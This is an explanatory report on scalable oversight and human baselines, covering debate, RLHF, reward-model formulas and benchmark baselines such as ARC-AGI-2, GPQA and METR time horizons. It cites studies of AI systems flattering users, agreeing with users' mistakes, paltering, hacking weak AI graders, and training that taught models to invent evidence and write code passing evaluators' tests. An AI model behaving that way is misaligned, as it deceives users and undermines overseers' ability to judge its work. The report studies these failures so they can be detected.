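# Debate and human baselines as checks on the accuracy of AI answers

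## Checking an AI answer when the right answer is unknown

Debate and human baselines are two ways to check how accurate an AI system is when the people relying on it cannot look up the right answers. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task as the AI system. Both methods exist because ordinary checks stop working once a system does work that its supervisors could not do, or could not do in the time they have.

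### The ordinary checks

The simplest check is an answer key. Somebody writes questions, records the correct answer to each, and counts how often the system's answers match. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used one such test, QuALITY. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method.) Each QuALITY question is about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and three to five people with no time limit determined the right choice. Computer programs can be checked in a better way, by running them. APPS, a collection of programming problems that Wen and colleagues also used, has an average of 34 small tests per problem, and a program counts as correct if it passes them all. When neither method is available, one can pay experts to take their time checking an answer, but this is slow and expensive,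 and it requires someone who knows enough to do it.

Researchers call the correct answer the ground truth. In an experiment, the experimenter knows the ground truth, but the judge has to decide whether an answer is right without knowing it. The judge is either a person or a trusted but weaker AI model.

Even a good answer key checks only the final answer, so a system that guesses an answer and then tests whether it fits gets the same mark as one that derives it properly. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, but does not claim to have shown, that training systems on whether their final answers match the key encourages this guessing.

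Without an answer key, tests or experts, a judge has only their impression of the answer. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this situation as one where the AI system knows more about the task than the people rating it, and they cannot currently discern some quality of the answer that people could know in principle. AISI's example is a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run, though someone could still run it to find out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) name creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas where it is much harder to verify answers with a program.

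Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly for work that people cannot efficiently judge. The term also covers proposed methods for letting a weaker judge accurately supervise a more capable system. Most try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones that people can be trusted to make.

### What the check is for

A check can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs the judge to be right about that answer, and if the judge is wrong, the harm is limited to one mistake.

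The judge's errors are a worse problem when a developer uses the verdicts as the reward in training, because the system learns to repeat whatever earned the reward. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a deserved reward.

A third purpose of checking answers is to test claims about what a system can do, for instance that it answers medical questions as well as doctors. Such a claim needs an accurate success rate over a fair sample of questions. A few misjudged answers are acceptable, provided the errors do not tend to favour the system. They may well do so, as Wen and colleagues warn that companies train, evaluate and advertise models on ratings from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each. Debate is meant for the other two purposes, accepting answers and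 supplying rewards, while human baselines are meant for testing these claims.

### Why a reward for approval is not a reward for truth

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a language model a prompt, the model writes responses, a reward signal rates them, and the developer updates the model so that highly rated responses become more likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The rating can be based on correctness if there is an answer key, but otherwise it has to come from another source.

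In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on the judgments of people who compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Asking them about every response during training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and trains the language model against those predictions. The reward model is usually fitted using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher.

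Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training against such scores does in the ideal case. The trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × r)

where β stands for how hard the developer pushes for reward, as against staying close to the original model. Suppose a model is equally likely at first to correct a user's mistake and to agree with it, and the raters' tastes have left the agreeing response one point ahead. At β = 1 the trained model agrees about 2.7 times as often as it corrects. At β = 3 it agrees about 20 times as often. Whether the response is true appears nowhere in the formula. Truth counts only to the extent that the raters noticed it and preferred it.

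Raters' approval often matches the truth, but selecting answers for approval does harm where the two differ. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and produced 128 responses to each, half agreeing with the mistake and half correcting it. Publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict raters' preferences, scored the agreeing responses higher, on average, for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and so favoured the correction on most of them. When the researchers drew more and more responses and kept only the top-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the others.

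OpenAI met the same problem in a product. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been holding such behaviour in check. Before the release, some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The company had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it for problems. It began withdrawing the update within days.

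The loss can take forms other than flattery. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), over 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, far more than before. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

Developers can try to avoid the weaknesses of human raters by having an AI model do the rating, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It is cheaper, and the AI rater has no feelings to flatter. But the model being trained can learn to win the rater's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific prompts with a weak AI grader that agreed with a stronger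 reference panel 76–82% of the time. The weak grader's scores climbed steeply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A better grader, with 92% agreement, reduced the gap but didn't close it. The panel was a stronger judge, but it could also be wrong.

Giving an AI evaluator the true answers to a small share of questions seems to help a lot. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI evaluator judged whether each answer was correct. With long enough training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and 1% was nearly as good. The experiment used arithmetic-like problems with whole-number answers, and the result is encouraging for problems of that kind. It helps less where nobody has the true answer to even 1% of the questions.

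### The experiment by Wen and colleagues, and its re-analysis

The best-known evidence that approval training misleads the judges comes from Wen and colleagues. They distinguished three rewards: actual correctness, the judgment of people under time pressure, and the automatic stand-in for those people that a developer uses in training. They worried that a model trained on the stand-in would learn tricks that also work on people.

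The researchers trained small language models on questions from QuALITY, cut down to two choices each, and on programming problems from APPS. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments in that task and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests. Human judges then assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For QuALITY the judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. For programming they were 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

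Approval rose and correctness barely moved. The evaluators' own accuracy got worse:

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

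The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. The trained model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests but failed the official ones. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

For about a year, researchers could cite these results as a natural outcome of standard training. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the QuALITY runs, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model being trained received only the story's opening, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model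 trained this way can learn to sound right but can hardly learn to be right, and the reward model could not reward it for being right anyway. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original set-up, their trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then repaired one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced the old language model with a newer one, and changed the prompts to ask for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%, which is chance. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the missing text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer climbed while accuracy fell. The older model or the prompts therefore seem to have played some part in that effect,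 although they attribute it entirely to the missing text in the re-analysis's summary.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that its input cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's side replied that the information was left out deliberately, to imitate hurried people who cannot check long texts. The published paper does not mention this and presents the set-up as ordinary practice. The human study still shows that its readers accepted many more wrong answers from that model, but the 24-point rise is not a sound estimate of what normal RLHF does. The QuALITY half of the experiment is better read as showing what training produces when the grader has no access to the evidence. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

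### The two safeguards

Debate is meant to give the judge better material to work with, without making the judge more capable. The idea, from a 2018 proposal, is that a person who could never have found the flaw in an answer may still be able to check a flaw that somebody else points out. A second AI system, as capable as the first and rewarded for winning, has the skill to find the flaw and an incentive to look for it. The method then depends on whether the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

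Multi-agent debate is a different technique that shares the name. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it as several models each answering a question, reading one another's answers, revising their own over a few rounds, and choosing a final answer by majority vote. There is no judge, no model has to take the opposing side, and no model is rewarded for convincing another. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that most of the gain came from voting among independent answers, which alone raised one small model's average accuracy from 72% to 77%. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), discussion beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. A vote among nine independent answers did as well as discussion on the first two tests and 2.3 points better on common sense, using less than a third of the tokens. These studies test whether models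 improve their answers by talking to each other. They don't test whether a weak judge decides better after hearing both sides. In the rest of this report, "debate" means the version with a judge.

A human baseline compares a system's overall accuracy with that of people, but it can't show whether any individual answer is right. A score of 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is hard to interpret without knowing how specialists do on the same questions. The comparison still needs ground truth, since the experimenter has to mark both sets of answers. If a system outperforms specialists on questions that people can mark, it may deserve some trust on similar questions without a known answer, though the assumption that the questions are similar is the weak point of this inference.

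Experimenters also use "baseline" for any point of comparison, which can be mistaken for a human baseline. Elasky and colleagues compare debate with a "consultancy baseline", in which a single AI system argues for its own answer unopposed. Their judges are AI models, so this baseline doesn't measure human performance. They also test the judge with only the problem and the proposed answer, without any arguments. This is a control condition, which measures the judge's accuracy without the method under test. A control condition with human participants is still not a human baseline. The 42.9% error rate in the study by Wen and colleagues measures how often people misjudged a model's answers, not how well the same people would have answered the questions themselves. An experimenter might find that debate raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% and still not know whether people doing the task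 would score 50% or 95%.

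## How human performance baselines are measured

To measure a human baseline, researchers recruit people, give them the same task as the AI system, mark their work and combine the marks into a single score. Each step can change the score a lot, and a reader who sees only a human score of 80% cannot tell how each step affected it.

### Choosing the people

"Human performance" may refer to an ordinary adult, a skilled worker, a specialist or the best person in the world. The right comparison group depends on the claim. A company that says its model answers medical questions as well as doctors has to test doctors. For claims about general intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world work requires knowledge that people usually learn in school. *TasteVal* (2026) needed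 a narrower group because it tests judgment in designing research experiments. Its 24 participants had research experience directly related to the tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), however, the usual human reference is a sample that is "easy to get", such as graduate students or collaborators.

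Atari video games, long a standard test for systems trained by reinforcement learning, show how much this choice matters. Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

(AI − random) / (human − random)

A system that does no better than random button-pressing gets 0%, and one that matches the human gets 100%. The formula also works for exams. On a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a model that scores 85% when people score 70% has a normalised score of (85 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 133%.

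For years, the "human" in the Atari formula was a player whose results were published with those of DQN, an early game-playing system. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call this a beginner's baseline and replace it with the world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games they studied. The median world record is about 4,400% on the old scale, where 100% matches the baseline player. Rainbow, then the leading system, had a median of about 200% on the old scale but 4.2% when measured against the records. It beat the record in two games.

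Suppose random play earns 100 points, a beginner 1,100, the AI system 2,100 and the record holder 50,100. After the random score is subtracted from each total, the same play by the system scores 2,000/1,000, or 200%, against the beginner and 2,000/50,000, or 4%, against the record holder.

Researchers usually stopped the AI systems after 30 minutes of play, while record holders played for hours, but this difference explains little of the gap in scores. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and lifted the time limit, its median score rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record, and the number of records it beat went from one to three. Calling Rainbow "superhuman" was misleading, because it was better than a beginner at most games but far worse than the best players.

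### Recruiting and paying them

People who are bored, rushed or badly paid score below what they can do. Developers take care to get a model's best performance when they test it, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should likewise get enough time, suitable tools and a strong incentive. The paper covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A baseline that is too low makes the model look more dangerous than it is in such a test, and more impressive than it is in an advertisement.

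Researchers have several ways to get honest effort from participants. *GAIN* (2026) asked crowdworkers whether to comply with a workplace rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision. It admitted only people aged 23 or over with work experience, and it included dummy scenarios that stated which action to select, to catch anyone who wasn't reading. *TasteVal* paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. Its baseline therefore measures well-prepared specialists and is higher than the same people would score without preparation.

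### Giving people the same test

A comparison is only fair if both sides face the same items under similar conditions. Testing people is expensive, so researchers often give them only a sample of the items. The comparison stays mostly fair if the sample is random and the researchers recalculate the AI system's score on it. *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, drew 20 of its about 6,000 items at random for each of 32 abilities, gave the resulting 640 to 24 people, and compared their scores with the models' scores on the same 640.

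Borrowing a baseline from an older study is even cheaper, but riskier. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on psychology experiments and takes most of its human figures from the original experimenters' data. But no public data existed for its visual recognition task, so it uses the statistics that the original study reported. Its images are probably easier than the photographs in that study. People would likely do better on them, so the borrowed figure is probably too low and makes the AI look better by comparison than it should.

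Access to tools also changes what a baseline measures. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents build software for a simulated business user, let its two human participants use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent they were compared with also ran on Opus 4.8, so the study compares an AI system working alone with people using the same model. It doesn't measure what people would achieve unaided. The *TasteVal* experts could also use Opus 4.8 to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Those are the skills under test, so the baseline still measures human skill.

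Time is harder to equalise, because a model may read in seconds what takes a person ten minutes. One option is to give both the same number of hours, as *TasteVal* did. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that in many cases the time limit should be close to what a real attacker would have. For most other claims, too, the sensible limit is the time people have when they do the job.

### Combining several people's answers

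Once several people have answered each item, the researcher can average their scores, take the majority's answer, or count an item as solved if anyone solved it. These methods give very different results. If five people each get 80% of two-choice questions right and their mistakes are independent, their average is 80%, but a majority vote among them is right 94% of the time, and at least one of them is right 99.97% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the hard questions, so the actual differences are smaller, but the three methods still rank in the same order.

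The average describes a typical member of the group, and the majority vote describes a small committee. The "anyone solved it" figure doesn't describe the performance of any person or group, because picking the one right answer out of five takes an answer key. It can show that a task is within human reach, and *H-ARC* (2024) used it for this purpose on the first version of ARC, a set of visual puzzles. About ten people from the internet tried each puzzle, with three attempts each, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. *H-ARC* notes that the figure grows with the size of the crowd. If each person has probability p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a puzzle that only 30% of people can solve, that chance is 97% with ten people.

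Using the best human attempt at each task as the baseline has a milder version of the same effect. At least two experts tried every *TasteVal* task, and the best result became the baseline, so the AI system is compared with a composite of the experts' best attempts. In *AppSci-Bench*, the agent did worse than the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks but beat the weaker one on all but three, so whether it is "below human level" depends largely on which attempt is used as the baseline.

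### How uncertain the number is

A score on a sample of questions is an estimate of the score on all questions of that kind. For a person who gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose one person gets 80% on 50 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 0.057, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, from 69% to 91%. A model's score of 88% falls inside that interval, so this evidence doesn't show that the model is better.

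Giving the model and the person the same 50 questions often makes the comparison tighter, because neither can draw an easier set. But here the model got only four more right, 44 against 40. In the case most favourable to the model, it answered correctly every question the person did, plus four more. If the two were equally good, all four of those questions would still go to the same side one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all match, so this isn't strong enough evidence either. Halving the interval would take four times as many questions.

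Testing the same people on more questions doesn't show how other people would do. If ability in a group varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average score of five members has a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, however long the test is. With 24 people, the interval narrows to about 4 points either way. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A baseline of one or two people, such as the pair in *AppSci-Bench*, can't be used to estimate how people in general would do.

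### GPQA: specialists and outsiders

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has two human baselines. One is the score of specialists in each question's field, and the other is the score of skilled people from other fields who could search the web. The second baseline measures how well someone can do with general ability and a search engine. The gap between the two scores makes GPQA useful for sandwiching experiments, which need judges who know less than the available experts.

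*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* gives an average of about 70% for domain experts on GPQA Diamond, a version of the test that researchers often report. The experts answered questions only in their own fields, so physicists answered physics questions and biologists answered biology questions. A physicist would count as a non-expert on the biology questions, so probably no individual could score 70% on the whole test. A model that does so has matched a panel of specialists, which is harder than matching any one of them. We can't tell from the score alone whether the experts fell short of 100% because they made mistakes or because the answer key contains errors.

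### ARC-AGI-2: an average and a guarantee

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the ARC puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For the original ARC, the official human figures on the hidden tasks came from just two people, who scored 97% and 98%. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) list the lack of a proper human baseline among the original's faults that they set out to fix.

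"ARC-AGI-2: A New Challenge for Frontier AI Reasoning Systems" reports testing 407 members of the public on individual computers in a conference room. Participants received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Performance showed no clear relationship with occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, which suggests that a different mix of participants would have produced similar results.

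People succeeded in 62% of their 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, including grids from many tasks that didn't make it into the final benchmark. On the selected tasks, the success rate was 66% across all attempts and 75% when the researchers aggregated the results by task. All of these rates may understate what people can do, because anyone who looked at a task for more than five seconds counted as having attempted it. Participants earned $5 for each success and had limited time, so it made sense for them to skip hard tasks.

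The more famous figure is 100%, because at least two people solved every task. *ARC-AGI-2* presents this as a result of the testing, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) repeats it as evidence that people with no training can solve all the tasks. But Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two participants had solved at least part of it within their first two attempts. Between two and ten people tried each task, so on some tasks most of them may have failed. The 100% is a fair guarantee that no task is impossible for people, but it is misleading as a human score, because a model that solved 80% of the tasks would be doing better than the average participant.

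### METR: measuring people in hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how long people take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on tasks from a few seconds to many hours long and then asked how long a task can be before an AI system fails half the time. They call this length the system's 50% time horizon, and they estimate it by fitting the curve

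probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%.

The people who did the tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR's staff did the shortest tasks. For most of the longer ones, outside contractors worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems, while METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. The study drew on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

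For most tasks, the human completion time, t, is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the AI systems' success better than the ordinary average did.

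Leaving out the failures is more questionable. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues discarded the rest because some people lacked the expertise for a task, and because the bonuses encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to something more profitable. But people who succeed at a hard task are likely to be the faster workers, so the recorded times, and the AI time horizons based on them, are probably too short. Kwa and colleagues accept this and have less confidence in the times for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When they counted failures and calculated a human time horizon with the method they use for AI, they got about 1.5 hours, although they had paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because of the incentives.

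The choice of people affects baselines for software tasks as much as for Atari games. METR gave five real problems from its own code to both the staff who maintained the code and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's "one-hour task" is therefore an hour's work for a capable newcomer, but perhaps 3 to 12 minutes' work for someone who knows the code well.

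Some of the human times are estimates by researchers, including those for 21 of the 169 tasks in the original study. METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of these tasks rely on an expert's value because the timings were missing or invalid. They also found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be the time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit, which took up between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes in 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues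 reviewed.

### Audits of published baselines

Researchers have known for some years that many human baselines are poor. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two well-known tests of language understanding. At the time, AI systems had overtaken people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and people ranked eighth on its leaderboard. The table covers five of the tasks, and the system score is the best among the top five systems.

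| Task | Items people answered | Items systems answered | Hourly pay | People's score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 100 | 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 500 | 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two contexts?) | 300 | 1,400 | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 166 | 166 | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
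| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 10,000 | 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only part of the test. The human score of 89% on BoolQ is based on 100 questions. By the formula given earlier, that score is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the systems' lead of 3.4 points could easily be chance. People answered every question on ReCoRD, so sample size doesn't explain the gap there, but Declerck and colleagues suspect that the pay of $3.60 an hour may. The two largest gaps in the table are on the task with the lowest pay and the task with undeclared pay, but five tasks that differ in many other ways are too few to show whether pay is the cause.

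Benchmarks also combined people's answers in different ways. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, while WiC used an average. In the first version of SQuAD, where people highlight the answer in a passage, the researchers measured human performance by scoring one worker's answer against the other workers' answers. Under exact matching, a person who highlighted "in 1945" where the others had "1945" would count as wrong. Declerck and colleagues think this method probably underestimated human performance. The second version of SQuAD switched to a majority vote.

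They concluded that neither the claims of superhuman language understanding nor the opposite claim, that people were still better, had adequate support. They advised benchmark makers to train and pay participants properly, to report who they were and how their answers were combined, and to publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline differently.

The same faults were still common two years later. In a 2025 position paper, Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations and argued that they need to be more rigorous and transparent. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, they found small samples or samples of convenience, people and models tested on different items, and no reporting of uncertainty. Drawing on Wei and colleagues' paper, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate in advance how many participants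 they need to detect a difference of the size they care about, and that they adapt tests designed for models so that people can use them comfortably. Wei and colleagues also object to reporting that a model is "above human average" without stating clearly how expert the humans were.

### Reporting standards

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, scores how well each benchmark reports human performance. A benchmark gets 0 points if it gives no human score and no reason for leaving it out, 5 if it mentions human performance only in passing, 10 if it states a score without explaining where it came from, and 15 if it states a score and explains it. The explanation has to say whether the people were average or expert. The criterion sets no minimum number of participants, so a benchmark that tested only two people could still earn 15 points.

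STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, goes into more detail. It applies to the reports that AI companies publish about their models, and its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each of its 28 criteria earns a full point, half a point or nothing. Three concern human baselines:

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
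|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias, such as experts all from one research group |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for the choice of statistics, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and the time typically spent on a question |

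The second criterion would expose the problem with BoolQ, since a company would have to disclose that people answered only a sample of the questions. It would also require the makers of a test like GPQA to state that experts answered only questions in their own field. The company's own report must include all of this, even if someone else collected the baseline and described it elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a weak baseline gets full marks if it is fully described.

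A company may also omit the human baseline if it explains why. McCaslin and colleagues expect the valid reasons to be that testing people would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or that the comparison would be uninformative, for example because earlier models already far outperform experts. The company must then offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of specialists or, for a less capable model, the performance of a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model only has to look acceptable beside another, and the comparison models keep improving, the reports may never show that all the models have become dangerous.

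## What a human baseline shows once AI outperforms people

A human baseline compares overall scores, so a system that beats it can still be wrong about any particular answer. This problem is clearest when the person checking the answer would have given a different one.

### When the person and the model disagree

Suppose a model gets 90% of yes/no questions right and a person gets 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person does no worse than usual on the questions the model gets wrong. On 1,000 questions the results would be:

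| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 630 | 270 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The person and the model disagree on 340 questions, and the model is right on 270 of those, or 79%. A person who overrules the model at every disagreement ends up with their own answers, so accuracy drops from 90% to 70%. Always deferring to the model keeps accuracy at 90% but means accepting all 100 of its errors. The model is wrong in 70 of the disagreements, about one in five, and the person can't tell which ones from either accuracy score. The other 30 errors are even harder to notice because the person made the same mistake.

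The person can beat the model only by overruling it selectively. Overruling it could gain them at most 70 right answers and lose them as many as 270, so they have to be at least 3.9 times as likely to overrule the model when it is wrong as when it is right. If the model were right 99% of the time, they could gain at most 7 and lose as many as 297, and they would have to be 42 times as likely. A human baseline doesn't measure how well people can tell when to overrule the model, a skill that debate also relies on.

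Assuming independent errors is also generous, because people and models often find the same questions hard. If both scores stay the same but the person also misses 70 of the 100 questions the model gets wrong, instead of 30, the model is right in 88% of the disagreements. When the two agree, they are right 91% of the time, hardly more often than the model alone. With independent errors, they would be right 95% of the time when they agree.

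### Averages hide the hard questions

The 90% is an average, so the model may do much worse on some questions. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) distinguishes a system's performance, its score on a particular test, from its capability, the underlying ability that produces the score. For a system that solves mazes, the performance might be 80% of the mazes in a test, while the capability might be the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding easy mazes to the test would raise the system's performance without changing its capability.

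Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions were easy and the model got 99% of them right. To average 90% overall, it would need to get only 54% of the 200 hard ones right, little better than tossing a coin. A user who asked only hard questions would then get correct answers about 54% of the time, even though the model beat people by 20 points overall.

Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will do after the test, and that scores broken down by difficulty predict this better than an average. But the evaluator has to know what makes a question difficult for the system, which may differ from what makes it difficult for people. Burden's example is a hypothetical chess program that can defeat a world champion but loses to an amateur. Even a good breakdown gives only the odds that the system will answer a given type of question correctly.

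### Tests that people no longer lead

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses the human baseline. By that standard, many well-known tests are solved. Specialists answering questions in their own fields averaged about 70% on GPQA Diamond, and Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, Google reported 77.1% for the same model, slightly above the human participants' average of 75%.

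FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025 and 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, when Epoch declared it saturated. A saturated test has too few remaining failures to tell good systems apart. The human baseline stops distinguishing between the leading systems earlier, once they all score above it.

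METR's time horizons have a different problem because they depend on timing people as they do the tasks. METR has acknowledged that few of its longest tasks have measured human times, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Timing people on longer tasks would be expensive. Four people attempting one month-long task would work about 640 hours, a quarter of the hours used in METR's original study, and some of them would probably fail.

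### Errors in the answer key

Once AI beats the human score, the natural standard is a perfect score, but people write the answer keys and can make mistakes in them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they may have passed those from memory.

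Professional mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, and its answer key also had errors. The corrected version that Epoch released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

When people score 70% and a model scores 90%, an answer key that is wrong on 3% of the questions makes little difference. When the scores are 96% and 98%, those errors could account for the whole gap. If the key and the model are each right on 97% of yes/no questions, with independent errors, they disagree on about 6% of the questions. The key is wrong in half of those cases, but a grader who trusts it will mark the model wrong in all of them.

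Audits that start from questions the models failed, as OpenAI's did, are good at finding answer keys that mark right answers wrong. They can miss keys that mark wrong answers right, because a model that gives the expected wrong answer passes, so the auditors don't check that question.

### 722 manuscripts and few people to judge them

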